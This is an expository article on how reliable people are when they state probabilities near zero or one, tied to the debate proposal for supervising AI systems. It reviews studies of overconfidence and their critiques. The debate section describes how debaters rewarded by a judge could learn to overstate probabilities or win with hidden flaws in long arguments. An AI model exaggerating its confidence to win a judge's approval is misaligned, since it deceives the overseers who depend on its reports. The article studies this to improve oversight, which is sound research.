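# Human reliability when stating probabilities near zero or one

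## What does a probability near zero or one claim, and where does a debate need one?

A stated probability is a number from 0 to 1 (0% to 100%) that expresses how sure a person is that a claim is true. An extreme probability is close to either end of that range, roughly below 2% or above 98%. Engineers give such numbers for the failure of a part and physicians for a rare disease, and people imply them whenever they call something certain or impossible. Psychologists have compared stated probabilities with the facts for decades, and have mostly found that people who say they are certain are wrong more often than that implies. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from doing harm, became interested more recently. One of their proposals for supervising such systems, called debate, asks a human to judge single steps of long arguments, and it depends on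 that human rarely being wrong about a step.

### Calibration

A person who gives a 70% probability to a claim that turns out false has not made a mistake, since she left a 30% chance that it would. The number describes her belief, and there is no "correct" probability in the world to check it against. Errors become visible only over many claims. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the early research, imagine a judge who assigns 70% to 10,000 independent statements of which only 25 prove true. Those assessments plainly lack calibration. A person is calibrated if, over the long run, the proportion of claims that are true at each probability she states equals that probability. If only 70% of her "80%" claims are true, she is overconfident, and if 95% are true, she is underconfident.

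A stated probability of 100% or 0% leaves no room for exceptions, so a single exception is enough to show that it was wrong. A stated probability of 99.9% could still be right after one error, but the error is evidence against it, because a set of ten such claims should contain an error only about 1% of the time.

To measure calibration, researchers collect many answers to questions with known answers, group them by stated probability (such as 60% to 69%), and compute the share of correct answers in each group. A calibration curve plots these shares against the stated probabilities. The method needs a great deal of data for probabilities near zero or one. Someone who says 99.9% but is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of making no errors in a hundred answers, and would then look better than she claimed to be. To show with 95% confidence that her error rate is below one in a thousand,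 a researcher would need about 3,000 answers without a mistake. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million, more than any psychological experiment will ever collect from one person. Most studies therefore pool answers from many people, although calibration properly describes an individual.

Pooling people's answers can also mislead. Lichtenstein and colleagues list the question of whether potatoes come from Ireland or Bolivia among the deceptive items, which most people get wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 people in 100 answer Ireland and each is 95% sure. Their stated confidence is 95%, the share of people who give that answer is 80%, and the share of those answers that are true is zero, because the potato is native to the Andes. Wide agreement among confident people is weak evidence of truth when the question misleads them, and an experimenter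 who asks only a few questions may include too many of this kind without noticing.

### Odds and log-odds

Percentages don't show clearly how much extreme probabilities differ. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so 90% becomes 9:1 and 99% becomes 99:1. The log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base ten, an increase of one unit in the log-odds multiplies the odds by ten, or one order of magnitude.

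| Stated probability | Wrong, if calibrated | Odds | Log-odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 9:1 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 99:1 | 2.00 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 999:1 | 3.00 |
| 99.9999% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,999:1 | 6.00 |
| 100% | never | no finite odds | infinite |

Moving from 99% to 99.9% cuts the stated chance of error tenfold, as does moving from 90% to 99%. In the middle of the scale, the same 0.9-point increase, from 50% to 50.9%, only changes the odds from 1:1 to 1.04:1. Probabilities near zero work the same way as those near one, since someone who puts the chance of a flaw at 0.1% is claiming to be 99.9% sure there is none.

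Log-odds also measure how much evidence a change of mind requires. The essay *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, on the site Read the Sequences, gives the example of a claim with a probability of 0.0001, or log-odds of about −4. Evidence that is 100 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false adds 2, which raises the log-odds to −2, a probability of about 1%. By the same arithmetic, getting from 99% to 99.9% takes evidence that is about ten times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. No finite amount of evidence can raise a probability to 100%, and the essay concludes that 0 and 1 should not count as probabilities. Whether or not one accepts that conclusion, "99%" and "certain" are infinitely far apart on this scale, although speakers treat them as close together.

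The scale matters for scoring people, too. A common measure of calibration, which Lichtenstein and colleagues take from the meteorologist Allan Murphy, is the average squared gap between stated probability and the share of claims that are true:

(1/N) Σ nₜ (rₜ − cₜ)²

Here rₜ is the probability stated for group t, cₜ the share of claims in that group that are true, nₜ the number of claims in the group, and N the total. Someone who says 70% and is right 60% of the time has a squared gap of 0.01. Someone who says 99.9% and is right 99% of the time has a squared gap of 0.000081, more than a hundred times smaller. Yet the second person is wrong ten times as often as the stated probability implies, and the first only a third more often. A logarithmic score, which uses the ratio between the probabilities instead of their difference, penalises the second person about six-tenths as heavily as the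 first. A study that reports only the squared measure can therefore find good calibration in people who are wrong ten times as often as their near-certain probabilities imply.

### Debate between two AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems by debate on questions too complicated for a person to judge without help. Two systems see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each system is trained to win as often as it can. To save human time, another model trained to predict the human's verdicts can judge most of the debates. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. Irving and colleagues treat this as an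 empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

Their example is a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. Neither discusses beaches, prices or other destinations. The judge sees a single path through a very large tree of possible arguments. The reason to trust that path is that two strong opponents chose it, and either would have used a better objection if they had one.

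Recursive debate makes the structure explicit. The debater who defends an answer breaks the argument for it into smaller claims, the subclaims, which together are meant to establish the answer. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, drew part of the tree for the holiday question, and its branches convert easily into a case for two weeks in Bali in January:

1. The traveller would rather be too hot than too cold.
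2. Her passport will arrive before the flight leaves.
3. She can afford the flight and the hotel.
4. Two weeks are long enough to get over the jet lag.
5. Any work calls she has to take from Bali are a minor nuisance.
6. No larger consideration outweighs these five.

The opponent attacks the subclaim that looks weakest, such as the one about the passport. The defender splits it again into three smaller claims: the expedited service takes two weeks, the flight is four weeks away, and the traveller has all the required documents. If the opponent disputes the two weeks, the human judge can look up the processing time. A subclaim small enough for the judge to decide directly is called a leaf question. The judge answers only that question, and whoever is right about it wins the debate.

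The same narrowing works on material the judge could never read in full. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one system writes a large software change and a second reviews it. The reviewer alleges that a function returns a wrong value on a particular input. The dispute moves to one step in that function's execution, then to the behaviour of a library the step relies on, and finally to which version of the library is running in production. A human can check the version in moments without understanding the code. A long calculation can be narrowed by halving. In each round, the defender states the result at the halfway point and the opponent picks the half that contains the error, so twenty rounds reduce a million steps to one.

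### Where the near-certainty comes in

The judge has checked one leaf, but Bali is the right choice only if all six subclaims hold. Suppose the subclaims are independent. If each is 90% likely, the whole case is 53% likely. At 99% each it is 94% likely, and at 99.9% each it is 99.4% likely. So 99% per subclaim is enough for a case with six subclaims, but if there were a thousand, the chance that all of them hold would be about one in 23,000.

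The per-step error, the chance that the human judges one leaf question wrongly, is separate from these probabilities. A judge who is tired or misreads a subclaim may decide against it even when it is true beyond reasonable doubt. A long argument needs true steps and a judge who reliably recognizes that they are true.

Both demands arose in experiments that Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update*, in which humans played the debaters and the judge and argued over physics problems. They mapped two honest arguments as trees, and each had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree filled in. The widest disagreement at any leaf was between roughly 100% and 96%, so the dishonest debater could concede that a step was very probably right and insist only on a small doubt. Such doubts can undermine a long argument, because thirty independent steps that are each 96% likely to be right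 have only a 29% chance of all being right. To side with the honest debater at a leaf, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano consider "probably unreasonable". They also found long, false arguments in which almost every step anyone checked was correct and neither debater could locate the flaw.

Extreme probabilities also cause trouble when the debaters state them. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim that is 98% likely to be true, where an honest debater says 98% and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater who gave the actual outcome the higher probability wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time, and training will teach both systems to exaggerate. They propose a logarithmic scoring rule instead. Over fifty such claims, the exaggerator scores about 0.02 points more than the honest debater on each of the 49 true ones, or about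 one point in total, but 5.3 points less on the false one. Honesty therefore scores better, provided that the human judge identifies the false claim. If she wrongly rejects one true leaf claim in a hundred, a debater rewarded according to her verdicts has no reason to state more than 99%, however strong its evidence is.

Not every argument is so sensitive to small changes in its probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have one debater assign probabilities to the other's subclaims, and for a correct argument to win they require stability, meaning roughly that small changes in those probabilities change the final answer only a little. It is unknown whether human judgments behave well enough for this. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists testing the effect of small perturbations on such protocols with human subjects among the questions on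 which the institute knows of no earlier work. Irving and Askell suspect that debate amplifies the qualities a judge already has, so that it would succeed with people above some threshold of ability and fail with those below it, and they do not know on which side most people fall. Part of the answer must depend on whether people can supply probabilities near one, or recognise them when someone else does, because a long argument needs each of its steps to be very probably right. Psychologists can test this without any AI.

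## How often are people wrong when they say they are certain?

In the best-known study of this question, *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein examined answers that people were completely or almost completely sure of. Over five experiments they varied the questions, the response scale and the penalty for a wrong answer. In every experiment, people were wrong far more often than their stated confidence implied.

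### Certainty on a scale from zero to one

In Experiment 1, 361 people answered general-knowledge questions and stated how likely they were to be right. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used four formats, which an item about absinthe can illustrate:

- The person completes the sentence "Absinthe is a ..." and states the probability, from 0 to 1, that the answer is right.
- The person reads a single claim, such as that absinthe is a precious stone, and states the probability, from 0 to 1, that it is true.
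- The person chooses between "liqueur" and "precious stone" and states a probability from 0.5 to 1. The scale starts at 0.5 because anyone who thought the chosen answer less likely than that would have chosen the other.
- The person sees both answers and states the probability, from 0 to 1, that a particular one of them is right.

Absinthe is a liqueur. Plous notes in his textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* that many people confuse it with amethyst.

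When people gave an answer a probability of 1.00, they were right about 72% to 83% of the time, depending on the format. Claims they called impossible, with a probability of 0.00, were true 20% to 30% of the time. A calibrated person would have made no errors in either group. Odds of 2.6:1 to 4.9:1 in favor would have matched the accuracy of the "certain" answers, and odds of 2.3:1 to 4:1 against would have been right for the "impossible" claims.

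Rounding cannot explain much of this error. Some of these people may have rounded up to 1.00 from, say, 97%, but even if everyone who wrote 1.00 had meant 95%, only about 5% of those answers should have been wrong, and 17% to 28% were. People also made the mistake when they had to supply the answer themselves, so it does not depend on seeing a tempting wrong answer.

### Certainty expressed as odds

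The researchers also wanted to check that people hadn't simply misunderstood probabilities, so in the next experiments they asked for odds. Odds have no upper limit, so someone who is almost certain can write 1,000:1 or 1,000,000:1 instead of having to choose between 0.99 and 1.00.

The 66 people in Experiment 2 received 106 pairs of causes of death, such as leukaemia and drowning. For each pair, they chose the cause they thought kills more people in the United States and stated the odds that they were right. The table compares their accuracy with what their odds implied. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

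| Stated odds | Right, if calibrated | Right in Experiment 2 | Odds that match the accuracy | Actual errors as a multiple of stated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 90.9% | 66% | 1.9:1 | 3.7 |
| 100:1 | 99.0% | 73% | 2.7:1 | 27 |
| 1,000:1 | 99.9% | 81% | 4.3:1 | 190 |
| 1,000,000:1 | 99.9999% | 90% | 9:1 | 100,000 |

People who stated odds of 100:1 should have stated odds of less than 3:1 to match their accuracy. According to Plous, confidence and accuracy agreed fairly well up to about 3:1, but accuracy hardly rose as the stated odds went from 3:1 to 100:1. Above 100:1 it rose again, but far more slowly than the stated odds. From the first row of the table to the last, the stated odds grow by a factor of 100,000, while the odds that match people's accuracy grow by a factor of less than five.

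The stated odds were still informative, since people were wrong on 34% of the answers to which they gave odds of 10:1 and on 10% of those to which they gave 1,000,000:1. But 10% is far higher than the one-in-a-million chance of error that the larger odds imply. These figures come from about 7,000 pooled answers, and a few participants may have supplied many of those at 1,000,000:1.

The numbers in popular accounts sometimes differ from the original results. Alexander (2017), in *Probability and Predictions*, writes that people who see a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong are wrong 15% of the time, and those who see a one-in-a-million chance are wrong 5% of the time. He concludes that they are fifty thousand times as confident as they should be. No single 1977 experiment produced both error rates, and in Experiment 2 the rate at 1,000,000:1 was 10%, twice the rate he gives. His general conclusion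 still holds, because the gap between stated and actual error rates was even larger in that experiment.

Many people are unfamiliar with odds, so the participants might not have known what 1,000:1 implies. In Experiment 3, the researchers therefore gave 40 people a 20-minute lecture on odds and probabilities before they judged 106 items. They also handed out a chart for converting between the two. The lecture emphasized odds between 1:1 and 2:1, which people need to express mild doubt. Someone who uses only whole-number odds has to jump from 50% to 67%.

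The lecture made little difference at the top of the scale. Plous reports that people who had heard it still gave odds of at least 50:1 where about 4:1 would have been right, and 1,000:1 where they should have given 5:1. Odds of 5:1 correspond to about 83% correct answers, compared with 81% at 1,000:1 in Experiment 2, a difference that could easily arise from testing different people. The participants had a chart showing what their odds meant and still gave odds that were far too large, so unfamiliarity with odds is not the main cause of the error.

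### Betting on the answers

People often say "a million to one" when they only mean "very sure". If the participants used odds this loosely, their answers would reflect a habit of speech and overstate how sure they were. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested this by offering a bet.

The 42 people in Experiment 4 answered 106 items and then considered a game that covered every answer to which they had given odds of 50:1 or more. The experimenter had a bag of 100 white poker chips and 2 red ones, so the odds of drawing a white chip were also 50:1. For each answer covered, the experimenter would draw one chip and put it back. The participant would pay one dollar for every wrong answer and receive one dollar for every red chip.

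A red chip comes up once in 51 draws on average. If q is the share of the participant's answers that are wrong, her expected gain per answer, in dollars, is

1/51 − q

On answers given odds of 50:1, a player breaks even if she is wrong once in 51 times, the error rate those odds imply. The game also included answers given higher odds, so a calibrated player who had used such odds could expect to win money. A player who knew she was wrong more often than her odds implied would expect to lose, and should have refused to play.

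Of the 42 participants, 39 were willing to play. According to Plous, the game would have cost them more than $140 in total, or about $3.60 each.

In Experiment 5, the researchers actually played the game, and 13 of 19 people agreed to take part. They gave 387 answers at odds of 50:1 or more, and 46 of those (12%) were wrong. Calibrated people would have made no more than seven or eight errors. The players' accuracy matched odds of about 7:1. The red chips could be expected to bring them about $8 in total, but they owed $46 for wrong answers, so the average player stood to lose roughly $3. Plous puts the individual losses at between $1 and $11, and adds that the experimenters did not collect the money.

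People who had used their odds only for emphasis and knew they were wrong about one time in eight would have expected to lose ten cents on every answer. Most participants accepted the game, which suggests that they meant the odds they gave and mistakenly believed their error rate was below one in fifty.

The game gives no evidence about the larger numbers, though. A participant who had written 1,000,000:1 but privately believed something like 60:1 would also have accepted, because the rules treated all odds above 50:1 alike. A smaller share of people accepted when they had to pay (13 of 19, compared with 39 of 42), so some may have had doubts that their odds didn't reflect. With samples this small, the difference could also be partly chance. Larger rewards may not make people more careful in any case. Plous cites 1974 work by the psychologist Joan Sieber, who found that overconfidence grew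 when people had more reason to do well.

### Later quizzes

The 1977 experiments might have contained an unusual number of misleading questions. To avoid this in *How well do probability experts assess probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had their secretaries pick 500 items from almanacs, with instructions to leave out deceptive items and make the test neither too hard nor too easy. Participants chose which of two places has more inhabitants, which of two cities is farther from a third, or which of two events happened first, and gave each answer a probability from 0.5 to 1.

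Twelve untrained people said they were certain (probability 1.0) of 22.4% of their answers, and 15% of those answers were wrong, about 200 errors in more than 1,300. An accuracy of 85% corresponds to odds of a little under 6:1, which is somewhat better than in Experiment 1 three years earlier but still very far from certainty.

The same test included two groups who knew about calibration. Fifteen people the researchers had trained in earlier studies were right on 96% of the answers they called certain. Eight experts, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, were right on 97%. The trained group used 1.0 for 9.6% of their answers and the experts for 7.7%, both much less often than the untrained people. Two of the experts never used it, and another used it only for correct answers, so the errors came from the other five.

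The experts, who studied overconfidence professionally, were underconfident on average. They answered 75% of the questions correctly, while their mean stated probability was 68%. Even so, about 3% of the answers they called 100% certain were wrong. The judges in Barnes and Christiano's debates often needed at least 99% confidence in a single step, which is higher than the experts' accuracy on those answers.

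An average can hide errors at the top of the scale. Plous imagines someone who is 60% confident in half of her judgments and 100% confident in the other half, and who is right 80% of the time in each half. Her average confidence and average accuracy are both 80%, so by that measure she is neither overconfident nor underconfident, but she is wrong on a fifth of the answers she is certain about.

One of the largest recent surveys bears only indirectly on this question, because it does not report separately how accurate people were when they chose 100% confidence. In *The UK public is overconfident*, Egan (2024) asked a representative sample of 2,024 British adults to judge whether 30 statements were true or false and to state their confidence in each answer, from 50% to 100%. Their average confidence was 83%, and 68% of their answers were right. About 81% of the participants were overconfident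 by at least five percentage points. The average gap of 15 points is compatible with many different error rates at 100% confidence.

An earlier survey by the Behavioural Insights Team, the British organisation for which Egan works, does include that figure. Among 1,154 readers of its blog, answers given with 100% confidence were wrong 15% of the time. The readers had volunteered, and they judged only ten statements, so a single misleading statement could account for many of the errors. For example, only 35% of the readers correctly judged that heart disease is the biggest cause of death worldwide, and the average confidence across all answers to that question was 73%. Across the survey, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was only 0.03, although readers were generally right more often when they were more confident.

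Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, used a much broader set of questions. They had a program combine facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, into yes-or-no questions that require some reasoning. They then checked 2,000 of these by hand to make sure that wrong answers would result from lack of knowledge or poor reasoning, not from the wording. In January 2025, 545 people recruited online each answered ten of these questions, chosen at random. Because the 5,220 answers were spread over 2,000 questions, no single misleading question could dominate the result as it could in the ten-item survey.

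Participants could earn a bonus for reporting their confidence honestly, under a scheme that resembles the game with the poker chips. A computer drew a random number between 0 and 1. If the number was below the participant's stated confidence, she won a prize if her answer was right. If it was above, she won the same prize with a probability equal to the random number. With a true chance p of being right and a stated confidence c, her chance of winning is

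cp + (1 − c²)/2

A person's chance of winning is highest when the probability she states, c, equals the true probability, p, so she does best by being honest anywhere on the scale. Stating c when the truth is p lowers her chance of winning by (c − p)²/2. Claiming 100% when the truth is 81% lowers it by less than two percentage points, and claiming 100% when the truth is 99% lowers it by almost nothing. People therefore have very little reason to be precise near the top of the scale.

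The participants were right on 66% of the questions and their average confidence was 70%, so overall they were only mildly overconfident. For answers given with 100% confidence, Sun and colleagues estimate an accuracy of 81%. They estimated this by fitting a straight line through the answers at all levels of confidence, not by counting how many "certain" answers were right, and a curve might have given a different value. If this estimate is right, people who claimed certainty should have stated odds of about 4:1. When participants said they were only guessing, they were right 54% of the time. Almost all of their overconfidence therefore came from the answers they felt sure about, which is not apparent from the average gap of four points.

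In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues let people revise their answers after seeing one from a language model. When participants also saw the model's confidence, their accuracy rose from 62% to 70%, but their average confidence rose from 69% to 85%, so they became more overconfident. The experiment did not separately measure what happened to answers given with 100% confidence.

Most of these questions had two possible answers, so lucky guesses made participants look more knowledgeable than they were. If every wrong answer was in effect a blind guess, an error rate of 15% among "certain" answers would mean that 30% of them were guesses, half of which were right by luck.

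Researchers have often asked people to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the length of a river, by giving a range that they are 98% sure contains the true value. A person who leaves equal doubt on both sides is claiming that there is a 1% chance that the value lies above her range and a 1% chance that it lies below. Plous reports figures that Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips compiled in 1982 from nearly 15,000 such judgments. The true value lay outside the range 32% of the time, sixteen times the 2% implied by the participants' stated confidence.

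*Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination*, a national survey, tested anaesthesiology residents on a medical subject where mistakes can have grave consequences. The residents answered 13 questions about how to establish brain death and marked the answers they were confident about. This mark is weaker than a claim of certainty and cannot be converted into a probability. Of the marked answers, 9.2% were wrong, compared with 36.7% of the others. As a group, the residents were cautious, since they marked 64% of their answers as confident and got 81% of all answers right. Even so, about half of them gave at least one wrong answer with confidence.

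## Is the overuse of certainty real, or a product of the questions and the statistics?

Critics have disputed the quiz results since the 1980s. Some blame the questions, which quiz writers may pick because the answers are surprising. Others blame the statistics, because random errors in the numbers people write down can make a person with sound judgment look overconfident. Errors at the top of the scale can't cancel out, because nobody can write a number above 100%.

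### Misleading questions

Rome is farther north than New York. Most people find this surprising, perhaps because New York has colder winters. In the northern hemisphere, the colder of two cities is usually farther north, but a quiz writer who wants an interesting question will pick a pair for which this rule fails.

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, built a theory of confidence around this problem. They proposed that a person who doesn't know the answer to a question comparing two cities looks for a cue, such as climate, and bases her confidence on how often that cue gives the right answer in her surroundings. If the cue is right for 80% of city pairs, she says she is 80% confident. She will be right about 80% of the time on pairs drawn at random, but less often on a quiz with too many pairs for which the cue fails, and there she will look overconfident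 even though she has judged the cue correctly.

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, tested this idea by reviewing studies that used general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. They called a set of questions representative only if a study's researchers had defined a population, such as all German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and drawn from it at random. They counted every other set as selected, including some that may have been fair.

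| | Selected questions (95 samples) | Representative questions (35 samples) |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Average accuracy | 64% | 72% |
| Average overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |
| Average gap, ignoring its direction | 10 points | 3 points |

People were equally confident about both kinds of question, as the theory predicts, so the difference in overconfidence came from a difference in accuracy. The last row shows that the small average for representative questions is not the result of large errors in opposite directions cancelling out.

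Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, had already argued that randomly sampling questions is not enough to remove overconfidence. They cited an experiment by Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky in which people compared randomly chosen pairs of American states. When asked which state had more inhabitants, people were 75% confident on average but right 68% of the time. They were more overconfident on questions about voting rates and education, where they did no better than chance. Brenner and colleagues also cited a summary of about 25 data sets with random sampling. People were overconfident in all five sets where they got 65% or less right, and underconfident in all four where they got more than 78% right. On this view, overconfidence comes mainly from hard questions, whether or not they are randomly sampled.

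Part of the link between difficulty and overconfidence is a statistical illusion. Juslin and colleagues imagine four people who each have a 75% chance of answering a question correctly and whose average confidence is also 75%. On a particular test, two are lucky and score 80%, while the other two are unlucky and score 70%. The lucky pair look underconfident by five points and the unlucky pair overconfident by five. Anyone who sorts the four by score will conclude that people who find a test hard are overconfident, even though all four judged their chances correctly.

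To remove this effect from 17 of their own data sets, Juslin and colleagues measured difficulty on one half of the questions and overconfidence on the other. They also corrected for errors at the ends of the scale. Before the corrections, a ten-point drop in accuracy was associated with about six more points of overconfidence. Afterwards, it was associated with two more points, an increase that could be due to chance. They advise caution about the final figure because each correction rests on assumptions, and errors in those assumptions could add up.

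Among question sets of equal difficulty (about 65% correct), average overconfidence was 10 points for selected questions and 5 points for representative ones. Selection thus explains about half of the overconfidence on hard questions in this comparison. In later reviews, Harvey (1997) concluded that some overconfidence remains after researchers sample their questions properly, and Sieck (2007) that selection is an incomplete explanation. Sieck also describes an experiment in which people became less overconfident after learning how they had done on a few especially tough questions at the start of a test. Presumably they expected more trick questions, so part of their earlier overconfidence may have come from trusting the quiz to be fair.

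The review by Juslin and colleagues does not settle whether extreme probabilities are reliable, because all these figures are averages over whole tests, which can hide errors at the top of the scale. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's 1977 data are more useful because they allow a separate count of answers given odds of 50:1 or more. People were wrong on about 74% of those answers for deceptive items and about 8% to 9% for all other items. Well-calibrated people would be wrong on less than 2%.

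A small number of deceptive items can therefore produce a large share of the errors. If one in twenty of these confident answers concerned a deceptive item, then at the 1977 error rates about 12% of all the answers would be wrong, and deceptive items would account for nearly a third of the errors. But even on the ordinary items, people were wrong more than four times as often as their stated confidence implied. This comparison also favors them, because excluding the items that most people got wrong removes errors by definition and keeps the easy questions on which people did unusually well.

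Brenner and colleagues point out that nobody knows which population of questions an experimenter should sample. All large German cities form a clear population, but "general knowledge" does not. The right comparison depends on where someone will use the judgments, and a judge in a debate may face a debater who deliberately chooses misleading subclaims.

### Random slips

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, addressed a contradiction in the literature. When researchers know the true probability, such as the chance of drawing a coloured chip from a bag, and study what people report at each value, the reports are generally too cautious. Quizzes generally show overconfidence, but there researchers group answers by the reported probability. Erev and colleagues showed that random error in the reports can produce both results from the same judgments.

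Suppose a woman answers 22,000 questions and her private judgments are perfectly calibrated. She is 90% sure of 20,000 answers and 99% sure of the other 2,000, but she sometimes slips when writing these numbers down. She records one in ten of her 90% answers as "99%" and another one in ten as "80%", and she records one in ten of her 99% answers as "90%".

| Private judgment | Answers | Reported as 99% | Wrong among those |
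|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 99% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 18 |
| Total | 22,000 | 3,800 | 218 |

Of the 3,800 answers she reports as 99%, 218 are wrong, or 5.7%. That is nearly six times the 1% error rate she states, although her private judgments are unbiased. This happens because moderately confident answers are much more common than very confident ones, so mistakenly reporting even a small share of them as 99% is enough to raise the error rate in that group.

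If we group the same answers by how sure she privately is, instead of by what she writes, we get the opposite result and she appears underconfident. When she is privately 99% sure, she writes "99%" nine times out of ten and "90%" once, for an average of 98.1%.

Brenner and colleagues accept that the two ways of plotting the data give different pictures, but they think neither is needed to detect overconfidence. Subtracting average accuracy from average confidence gives the same result with either plot. In the example, the woman's average report is 90.6% and her accuracy is 90.8%, so this test correctly shows no general overconfidence. In many quizzes it does show some, which random slips in both directions cannot easily explain. But the test is of little use for extreme probabilities, since the same woman passes it even though almost 6% of her "99%" answers are wrong.

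Juslin and colleagues fitted a model to nearly 40,000 answers from their laboratory, all to representative questions. The model assumes that people's private judgments are calibrated but their reports are noisy. It reproduced the pattern in the answers very closely. The best fit required reporting errors with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, on a scale that runs only from 50% to 100%. With reporting errors that large, a person who is privately 86% sure will quite often write 100%. A calibrated person is wrong on 14% of the answers she is 86% sure of, which is close to the 15% error rate among "certain" answers in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1980 quiz.

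This agreement does not prove that slips are the cause. Juslin and colleagues estimated the size of the slips from the same answers that the slips were meant to explain, and such a model may count a real bias as noise. Asking people the same question twice would be a more direct test, since a random slip should often disappear the second time.

Slips are also a poor explanation for the largest odds in the 1977 experiments. People who gave odds of 1,000,000:1 were wrong on 10% of those answers. They chose the answer they thought more likely, so if their private judgments were calibrated, even their pure guesses would have been right half the time. To produce a 10% error rate, slips would then have to account for at least a fifth of the million-to-one answers, even if every slip was a pure guess with its odds overstated by six orders of magnitude. Most participants also agreed to bet on their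 answers at 50:1 or more when they had a chance to reconsider whether they meant such high odds.

### The top and bottom of the scale

A slip can move a report of 80% in either direction, so some of the answers in that group belong higher and others lower. At 100% there is no "higher". Juslin and colleagues write the reported probability x as the private judgment T plus an error e:

x = T + e

When someone reports a probability of 100%, their private judgment can be at most 100%, so any error must have raised the report above that judgment. Similarly, any error in a report of 0% must have lowered the report below the private judgment. Even small errors will therefore make claims of certainty and impossibility look overconfident.

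On a scale that starts at 50%, the effect reverses at the bottom. Someone who writes "50%" may still lean towards her answer, but not away from it, because she would then have picked the other one. Her "guesses" should therefore be right slightly more than half the time. In the survey by Sun and colleagues, people who said they were guessing were right 54% of the time. The effects at the two ends partly cancel in an average over the whole test. On a scale from 0% to 100% they add up, since slips at either end look like overconfidence. Juslin and colleagues warn that on this longer scale nobody can separate the effect from a real bias just by looking at the errors. Their warning applies to much of Experiment 1 in the 1977 study.

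Odds have no upper limit, yet people who stated odds in a 1977 study still overstated their accuracy enormously. The end of the probability scale therefore cannot be the whole explanation for the overuse of certainty.

Researchers can also study overconfidence without asking for probabilities. *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* describes experiments in which people estimated an unknown quantity when an error in one direction was worse than an error in the other. Similarly, if a missing chair at a meeting is worse than a spare one, the person ordering chairs should add more spares the less sure she is of the attendance. People in the experiments adjusted their estimates less than their actual knowledge justified, as though they knew the answer more precisely than they did. A percentage scale could not have caused this, because they did not use one. However, the experiments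 concern ordinary uncertainty and do not measure how often people are wrong when they feel 99.9% sure.

### What matters to someone who relies on the report

The dispute is mainly about whether the human mind is biased. Harvey complains that those who explain overconfidence by random error seem to use "overconfidence" to mean something quite different from what cognitive psychologists set out to explain. The size of the error matters more than its origin to a person who has to act on somebody else's "99%".

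Budescu and Johnson (2011), in *A model-based approach for the analysis of the calibration of probability judgments*, distinguish two quantities that are easy to confuse. One is the chance that a claim is true given that someone has reported a certain confidence c:

P(true | report = c)

The other is the average report people give when a claim has a given chance of being true. A psychologist who wants to know whether people translate evidence into numbers correctly may be interested in this average, but someone who receives a report and doesn't know the truth needs the chance that the claim is true. In the invented example, that chance is 94.3% for every report of "99%". The 4.7-point gap matters just as much to the recipient if it comes from noise rather than bias, because the claims are wrong equally often either way.

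Gigerenzer considers it a mistake to compare a degree of belief about a single event with a frequency over many events. Brenner and colleagues answer with the example of a lawyer who tells a client that she has a 99% chance of winning. The client may be justifiably upset to learn that he is right only 75% of the time when he says this. Brenner and colleagues also note that experimenters explicitly tell participants to use the scale so that 70% of their "70%" answers are right, and have sometimes paid them accordingly. Whatever the philosophical merits of Gigerenzer's objection, people are at the very least failing to follow these instructions.

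The distinction between noise and bias matters when the user can ask again. Suppose the woman in the example answers every question a second time and her slips are independent. She will report "99%" twice for about 1,620 of the answers she is privately 99% sure of, and for 200 of the others. About 36 of these 1,820 answers are wrong, so requiring "99%" both times cuts the error rate from 5.7% to 2.0%. If she wrote "99%" because she consistently overrated her knowledge, she would write it both times and the second answer would add no information. Repetition doesn't help with deceptive items either, because she would fall for the same misleading cue again.

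How much to trust a stated probability also depends on what else the user knows, such as how hard the task is. Budescu and Johnson reanalysed two studies in which people stated their confidence before throwing a basketball at a hoop. In one, 45 people threw three times from each of 12 places. Among throws with the same stated confidence, people missed more often from farther away. In the other study, stated confidence no longer predicted whether the ball went in once Budescu and Johnson accounted for the distance and the person throwing. Averaging over distances had made confidence look more informative than it was. Similarly, a stated 99% may deserve less trust on a hard question than on an easy one, even when the same person gives both.

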